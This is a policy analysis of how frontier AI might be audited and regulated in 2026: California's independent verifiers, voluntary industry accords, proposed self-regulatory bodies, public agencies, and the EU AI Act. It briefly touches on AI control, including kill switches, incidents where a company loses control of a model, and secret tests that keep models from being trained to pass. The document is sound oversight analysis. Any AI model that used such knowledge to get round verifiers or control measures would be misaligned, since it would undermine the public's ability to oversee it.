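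Oakland Privacy and Transparency Coalition.ai supported the 2025 version of AB 1405, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Industry associations, including TechCA, opposed it.

#### Independent verification organisations

SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier. An *independent verification organisation* (IVO) is an auditor that the agency recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, says that IVOs must use credible methods and stay independent of the companies they assess. The agency will convene working groups to help identify safety standards. Each year, an IVO must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and any funding that bears on its independence.

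The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper, as the source of the bill that became the law. But the law offers a far weaker reward for an audit than he proposed. According to Mondaq, if somebody sues over harm caused by an AI model, the fact that the company had an audit "is relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

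Suppose a developer expects lawsuits to cost it $20 million a year, and meeting an IVO's standards would cost $5 million. A complete safe harbour would be worth buying. If an audit only persuaded courts to reduce the payments by 10%, it would save $2 million, and the developer would do better without it. A critical audit might even help the person suing. But a developer that can lose in court has its own reason to be careful, so California's approach does less damage if the auditors are lax.

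The minimum standard also remains thin. SB 53 relies on frontier companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies the means to check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as a way to gather evidence before writing firmer rules. But an auditor who checks compliance with such a law may largely be checking whether a company kept its own promises, so a company that promised little could pass easily.

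According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier, more ambitious version of SB 813 included a state commission on AI standards and safety. That version covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as well as audits of compliance with the law. The enacted version gives the work to the existing agency. This avoids the cost of a new body, but the agency will still need staff who can tell a good IVO from a bad one.

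#### The governor's order

Governor Gavin Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26, signed on 18 September, brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The agency now has until 1 May 2027 to publish what an auditor must show to become an IVO and how it can lose that status. Mondaq gives two dates for opening the register of auditors, 1 May and 1 December 2027.

The order also called for the agency to consult national experts and send the governor recommendations by 16 November 2026. They were to consider whether IVOs should work on site at frontier developers and whether IVOs should verify the companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments. They were also to consider a government-verified "kill switch" for shutting down a frontier model and wider reporting of incidents in which a company loses control of one.

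To verify a risk assessment, an IVO would have to decide whether the company's conclusions were right, not just check that the company had written one. This would make the IVO's own competence much more important. Singer and colleagues similarly say that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. The shortage of specialists makes that difficult to do by 2027.

### Compulsory audits, voluntary audits and evaluators on site

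Illinois's SB 315 requires audits, so a developer can't avoid scrutiny by not hiring an auditor, as it still can in California. But requiring audits doesn't necessarily give auditors a reason to be strict. Factories in Gujarat also had to be audited, and their auditors reported false results for as long as the factories chose and paid them.

The federal approach relies on promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. Each company hires its own auditor, so a company that disliked its auditor's findings could look for a new one. The accord has no legal force, so no official could use it to stop the company. Shareholders, customers or the press might object, but only if they learned why the company had changed auditors.

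Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also promised in a September 2026 essay to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators on site could see how staff make decisions and notice changes between formal audits, which would help make up for the short visits and limited access of most current assessments.

Working inside a company every day could also make evaluators more sympathetic to it, especially if they hope to be hired there. As long as the arrangement depends only on the company's promise, the company can end it. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to return is in a weaker position than a bank examiner, who has a legal right to enter. If California made embedded IVOs compulsory, it could give them the same right and prevent developers from replacing them without the agency's consent.

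### Who chooses the verifier?

The schemes differ most in what happens if a verifier is too lenient or too strict.

| Scheme | Who chooses the verifier? | Who pays? | Who can remove it? | What minimum must it enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Government, by revoking its licence; developer, by switching | Outcomes set by government |
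| Ball | Developer, if it joins | Developer, in effect | Commission, by revoking its licence | The private body's own standards, at first |
| California | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer, ordinarily | Agency, from the register or IVO list | State law, which leaves much to developers |
| White House accord | Each company | Each company | The company | None with legal force |

In every row of the table, the developer chooses its verifier. In the first three, government can remove a verifier for being too lenient, but only after discovering the leniency. A developer can avoid a strict verifier much more easily, by hiring a different one next time. The evidence from vehicle tests, credit ratings and Gujarat's audits suggests that this imbalance will tend to make verifiers lenient, even if most of them are honest and competent.

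Hadfield and Clark accept the risk because they think companies won't invest in better ways to test AI unless they can win customers by doing so, and that government is unlikely to invent those methods itself. Verifiers might have little reason to improve if a public body assigned them work.

Verifiers can compete for work without developers choosing them. A public body could assign and pay them as in the Gujarat experiment, with money from a levy on developers. Verifiers whose findings held up when a second team repeated their tests would get more work or higher fees. They would profit from finding problems others had missed and would gain nothing by pleasing the developer. Repeating a test on an AI model is practical if the developer preserves the exact version the first team examined and the software around it.

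This arrangement would put less pressure on verifiers to keep their prices down, and developers couldn't leave a slow or incompetent verifier. Developers would need a way to complain to the public body, which would have to know enough to tell whether the verifier had done poor work or the developer just disliked the result.

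## A single body for frontier AI: self-regulatory organisation or public agency

A public body that assigned verifiers to AI developers would need enough expertise to settle disputes between them. The heads of several frontier developers want one body to do much more than that. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposes an industry-funded self-regulatory organisation (SRO) like FINRA, the private regulator of American stockbroking firms. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block a model's release from its first day, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*. Either would be a single regulator, so they differ mainly over who should control it. (Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify countries as well as companies.)

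These proposals appeared while the government was restricting new models without a settled procedure. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI then limited the release of its next model under pressure from the White House. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that Anthropic negotiated for two and a half weeks without established rules. A developer might well prefer a strict regulator with known rules to officials who can act overnight, so its support for regulation doesn't prove that it expects leniency.

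### Hassabis, Google and the Treasury

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Hassabis proposes a standards body that would test the most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before being released in the United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write secret ones, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. It could also coordinate a slowdown in development, which would probably need an exemption from competition law.

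Industry would provide most of the body's funding. Hassabis told Axios that independent members should hold a majority on the board and that he wanted the body operating by the end of 2026.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), published a month before the essay, starts more cautiously. It proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, under a federal department. Each developer would publish its own safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed the framework. The developer could respond to the findings before the auditor finalised the report, which would go confidentially to the FARO. Audits of the models themselves would begin once the FARO had adopted technical standards.

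Google's version would therefore let developers choose their auditors, as Swiss banks do, with the same risk of leniency unless the FARO assigned the auditors.

Google's list of precedents mixes bodies with very different powers. It includes the American Medical Association (AMA), a voluntary body that doesn't license doctors, which is the job of state medical boards. It also includes the PCAOB, the national audit inspector, whose board the SEC appoints. A FARO modelled on the AMA would be a professional body with no power over developers, while one modelled on the PCAOB would be close to a public agency.

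The Trump administration has considered a similar plan. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report, said that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it and that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it. The regulator would report to the SEC, but its funding and tests were still unclear. Wall Street firms worried about AI-enabled cyberattacks would help AI companies set the standards. Because a dangerous model could harm these financial firms, their involvement would partly answer Macey's warning about regulators that hear from only one industry.

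### How a rule would be made, checked and appealed

Unlike the others, Mark Thomas's design specifies how an SRO would make and enforce a rule. Suppose the federal agency that supervises the SRO worries about models that developers use only internally. It would ask the SRO to propose a rule by a legal deadline. The SRO's technical staff would draft the rule with help from engineers on loan from the developers, and its board would vote on it. The agency would then approve the rule, send it back, or edit it within limits set by law.

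If the SRO failed to produce an adequate rule, the agency could write its own. Thomas thinks an SRO without this threat would write one set of rules that satisfied the law and then stop. The agency that supervises the SRO for the American electricity grid can order the SRO to deal with a particular problem, but can't impose consequences for a poor response. The SEC can add to or delete the rules of the SROs it supervises. Thomas would give the AI supervisor both powers.

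Once the rule was in force, a developer would have to pass safety tests before using a model, even internally. Enforcement staff, separate from those who designed the tests, would examine how the developer had chosen its data, trained the model and monitored it. If they thought the developer had broken a rule, they would first try to agree on a remedy with it. A developer that still objected could ask for a formal decision and appeal it to the SRO's board, then to the agency, and finally to a federal court. The SRO would impose lighter measures, such as extra testing, and leave large fines and suspensions to the agency.

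If the developer could keep using the model during those appeals, a dangerous model might run for months after failing, but if it couldn't, appealing a mistaken finding might use up most of the time in which the model was worth selling.

Thomas expects members to favour enforcement because every rule burdens some developers more than others, so some developers always gain when the SRO enforces it. That is less certain among half a dozen companies. Each can expect to be investigated at some point, so they may all prefer a lenient SRO.

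#### Who gets onto the board

Under Thomas's plan, independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. Developers would elect the industry governors instead of having one seat each, so that no single company could push through rules that suited it. He accepts that each founding developer might need its own seat until membership passes a set threshold. But there are so few frontier developers that this temporary arrangement could last a long time.

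A new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones. On a board with seven independent governors and five from industry, three industry governors could block any candidate. This would help ensure that developers respected the independent governors, but it would also let developers keep out anyone they feared. If three independent seats became vacant, industry could gain a five-to-four majority by rejecting every candidate. The law could prevent this by keeping governors in office until someone replaced them.

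Thomas prefers to fund the self-regulatory organisation through a levy on companies that supply computing power, rather than through direct fees from developers. The levy would separate the organisation's funders from its members less than it seems to, because Google and Amazon sell computing power and also develop AI models. Thomas would set a legal minimum for the levy, which would at least stop these companies from underfunding the organisation.

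#### What the Constitution requires

Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, sees a serious argument for giving private experts substantial authority over AI. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), the government has limited expertise and slow procedures, and other countries may trust an independent evaluator more than one run solely by the American government. But Frazier considers the argument incomplete, because audited self-regulation has failed repeatedly and faces constitutional barriers.

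One barrier to an AI SRO is the private nondelegation doctrine, under which Congress can't let a private body govern other people unless a government agency stays in charge. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the law behind horse racing's SRO because the Federal Trade Commission could reject the SRO's rules but not change them. Within weeks, Congress gave the commission the power to change them. In 2024 another appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI SRO might similarly have to wait for its supervising agency's review before forcing a developer out of the market.

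The need for approval also weakens one of the main arguments for an SRO, its speed. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) favours the idea partly because frontier AI moves faster than ordinary federal rulemaking. But the SEC can take up to 240 days to decide a disputed FINRA rule. If an AI supervisor took that long to approve each set of tests, and the SRO revised them every quarter as Hassabis suggests, the SRO would have written two more sets before it could use the first. The supervisor could instead approve a general method and let the SRO choose the tests. But the more the SRO decided alone, the harder it would be to persuade a court that the government was in charge.

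#### Expert pay on one side only

Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs $1 million a year, which a self-regulatory organisation could pay. He accepts that Congress could in theory let an agency pay that much and exempt it from some ordinary procedures, but says Congress has never given a direct regulator all these advantages together.

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) outside the civil service, funded it through fees, and let it inspect audit firms directly. For years it paid board members more than $500,000. Audit firms have no seats on its board, so its example shows that a regulator can pay experts well without giving the industry a share of control. However, it is subject to more political control, because the SEC can replace the board.

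Under Thomas's plan, the SRO's supervisor would also need experts to judge the SRO's rules, hear appeals and take over if enforcement failed, and it would have to hire them on government pay. A weak overseer can miss serious failures, as the Legal Services Board did at the SRA.

Thomas would build the supervisor around the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, then called CAISI. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that the centre's director resigned in July after about three months. The administration had replaced its first choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) says the centre has been renamed twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The law firm expects Congress to ask whether changes in leadership and staff have damaged the centre's capacity and independence.

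### The case for a public agency

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), former Treasury official Graham Steele draws on the history of financial regulation to argue that self-regulatory organisations can play only a narrow role in governing AI. His main point is that private regulators cannot replace public oversight.

*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) compares a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) for AI with FINRA. FINRA, which the SEC supervises, enforces securities laws that Congress has built up over nearly a century. An AI SRO would have no comparable body of law to enforce. If Congress created the SRO without passing such laws, its board would decide how much risk the public should accept.

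Thomas's plan partly meets this objection because it includes a statute, a supervisor that can write rules, and appeals to the courts. Hassabis's voluntary stage doesn't, because a developer could ignore the standards body without breaking any law. The pressure group Better Markets would be convinced by neither, since it finds little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even under SEC oversight.

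Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to set up a new expert agency with a much wider remit. It would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, protect data, and encourage competition in markets that AI depends on, such as cloud computing and search. They argue that American technology policy has built up "regulatory debt" by relying on laws written for other purposes, and that rules for a few frontier developers would add to it. The term is adapted from "technical debt", which programmers use for the extra work a quick fix creates later, when other software depends on it.

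This is a good argument against treating an SRO as a complete policy for AI. It is weaker on safety tests, because an agency with a wide remit might neglect rare disasters in favour of problems that generate more complaints, as the Financial Services Authority neglected the soundness of banks. A separate safety division with its own budget would reduce that risk.

#### Charters for AI companies

Representative Pramila Jayapal would give government far more control. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her National AI Charter Act, a framework she released on 1 October. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate. A new National AI Charter Authority, funded by charter fees, would approve smaller companies. Every charter would need reapproval after ten years.

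Companies would have to prove that high-risk systems are safe in isolated government test facilities before releasing them. Federal inspectors could order a company to shut a system down, and executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. Each company's board would include a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. Companies could own AI systems or the infrastructure they run on, but not both, so a company like Google would presumably have to split.

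The power to revoke a charter gives government a strong threat, because a company cannot trade without one, but it can be hard to use against a company that hospitals and banks depend on. Having Congress approve individual companies also invites lobbying by applicants and by rivals who want them refused. American state legislatures once granted corporate charters one at a time, and favouritism was among the reasons they moved to general laws that any qualifying business could use. Giving all the decisions to the new authority would reduce this problem.

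The framework doesn't define an "AI company", so nobody can yet tell how many businesses would need a charter. It would also let states adopt stricter rules and let their attorneys general enforce the federal ones. Companies would therefore face overlapping regulators, even though one federal authority would manage the tests.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Union already has a public regulator for the most capable models. Its AI Act of 2024 divides most enforcement among national authorities, but gives the European Commission sole power over the providers of general-purpose AI models. The Commission exercises this power through its AI Office. A developer of these models therefore can't find a more lenient regulator by moving from France to Ireland.

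The Act imposes extra duties on developers of models that could cause widespread harm. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of Thomas's threshold. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ultimately order a developer to withdraw it from the European market.

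The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. Developers can challenge fines in the EU's courts.

The Commission used the early period mainly to explain what the duties meant. In July 2025 it published a code of practice that independent experts had drafted after consulting developers, researchers and campaign groups. A developer that signs the code can use it to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta still had to comply with the law, whereas a developer that refused Hassabis's voluntary tests would have no legal duty to take others.

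The code shows that a public regulator can use the industry's knowledge without giving companies votes on a board. The Commission has had fining powers for only four months, which is too short a time to tell how strict it will be. An investigation has to give the developer time to respond, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission also funds the growth of European AI, so it has to balance that aim against strictness.

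### Would the president control the regulator?

Stavros Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that an American AI agency could not be independent. He concludes from *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court decision of June 2026, that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House. An official whom the president can dismiss at will might then block a model to punish its developer or approve one to reward a friend.

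Gadinis would model the setting of AI safety standards on accounting. The main international accounting standards board began in 1973 as a group of professional bodies. In 2001 it separated from the industry that funded it, and its members left their firms to work full time. Since 2009 securities regulators have been able to veto appointments, but they have no other control. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the board's standards. A similar board could write safety standards for AI, and auditors could check whether developers meet them.

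An AI standards board might produce good standards, but somebody would still have to act when a developer failed an audit. The United States has had an independent accounting standards board since 1973, but Enron's auditor still approved the company's misleading accounts. Congress responded by creating the PCAOB. An AI standards board would probably need a government enforcer too, which would bring back the influence Gadinis wants to avoid.

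The president can intervene even without an agency, as the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI showed. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who find this sort of "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary regulation. An agency with published rules and a duty to give reasons for its decisions would at least make unfair treatment easier to challenge in court.

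Thomas accepts that the president would control the SRO's supervisor and relies on the board for independence. Only the board could remove its members, whose terms would last more than four years. But the president's appointees could refuse to approve a strict rule, or bring a case against a company they disliked. The board would better protect rules already in force, because the appointees would find it harder to stop the SRO's staff from testing models under them.

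That protection may fade. The Cato Institute describes how authority over American securities firms gradually moved from private regulators to the SEC, which came to set more of the rules and review more decisions. It considers some of this shift justified, because SROs can punish firms and exclude them from the market. An AI SRO could likewise end up much like an agency, but with developers on its board.

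### One set of tests

A developer that spends an extra month testing a model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. A Lawfare article arguing for an SRO calls this a collective action problem. If one regulator made every developer take the same tests, careful developers would no longer be at a disadvantage, and none could choose an easier examiner. Both benefits require the tests to be mandatory, because a developer that expects to fail a voluntary test can opt out. Kahn quotes the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, who understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a precise plan for making them mandatory.

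A flaw in a shared test also affects every developer that uses it, as happened when four developers' security tests had the same fault, which came through the testing firm Irregular. The risk is greater while the science is unsettled. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that models outgrow tests, that published results often omit their uncertainty, and that a certificate may mean little once the model has changed.

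Its three contributors, two of whom are former government AI officials, would separate defining safety, building test equipment and evaluating models. Funders outside the industry would pay for the definitions, and developers would pay for shared equipment. Several evaluators could then test models against the same definitions. Under a single regulator, developers would still have one set of rules, and a second evaluator might catch what the first had missed.

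Security is a reason to limit the number of evaluators. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that a body with early access to every developer's models would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies. If several bodies divided the work, one break-in would expose fewer models, but spies would have more places to attack. A regulator could reduce both dangers by having evaluators work in a few secure facilities.

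A single regulator can also become a bottleneck. If six developers each released a major model every two months, it would have 36 models to review a year. If each review took 30 days, about three would be under way at any time. If delays stretched reviews to 90 days, there would be about nine. Developers could not turn to another regulator, just as builders of high-rise flats in England cannot.

#### Who else has to join

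Axios notes that the largest developers already have the lawyers and security staff to handle certification, while startups would struggle. An SRO controlled by its established members could make this worse by deciding who has to join. Hassabis would let the standards body set the benchmarks that define a frontier model. Thomas would give this decision to the supervisor, because existing members would want a boundary that suited them. Thomas's approach seems safer.

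Thomas thinks the cost of membership is trivial for any startup that can afford to train a frontier model. That is probably true, but his rules would also apply to businesses that use open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. These businesses could use only models on a government register and would have to declare, under penalty, that they hadn't weakened the safeguards. Foreign developers would have to follow the self-regulatory organisation's rules but could not vote on them.

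People outside the industry may also want a regulator to look at other harms. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that Google's plan helps to define what counts as an AI problem. A FARO would focus on national security and public safety, and leave jobs, privacy and children's use of chatbots to other laws. That focus suits a technical testing body, but Congress would still have to ensure that those other laws are adequate.

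### After the November 2026 elections

Of the proposals for a single body, only the European one is in force.

| Proposal | Who would control the regulator | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Board with an independent majority, under federal oversight | Proposal |
| Google's FARO | Mixed board under a federal department | Proposal |
| Treasury plan | Unclear; reports differ on whether the SEC or a Treasury official would supervise it | Under consideration when last reported, in September |
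| Thomas's SRO | Board with an independent majority, under an agency built from CAISSI | Proposal; needs a new law |
| Ramzanali and Lenhart's agency | Federal government | Proposal; needs a new law |
| Jayapal's charters | Congress and a new federal authority | Framework, not yet a bill |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | In force, with fines since August |

President Trump has given the American proposals little encouragement. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and later that month six companies signed the voluntary White House accord. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told him that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. After the elections Trump said he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*.

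Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The podcast host Rob Wiblin points out that a bill normally needs 60 votes to pass the Senate, and that overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. If every Democrat supported a bill, it would need four Republican senators to pass, and overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and at most 31 Republican representatives.

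But Democrats don't agree on what to build. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants an independent agency like the Food and Drug Administration, and Jayapal wants charters. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, prefers enforceable standards from the government's existing standards institute, with independent audits before release. Some incoming committee leaders have also lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from them.

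The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, may advance first. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting it to require more incident reports and to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. The new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, so developers would still have to comply with stricter state laws.

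Congress can also attach measures to bills that the president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. Wiblin thinks funding for CAISSI is the most obvious thing to seek in such a deal. The funding would leave open the choice between an SRO and an agency and would be useful for either, because Thomas's SRO needs a supervisor that understands its work and a public agency would need many of the same experts.
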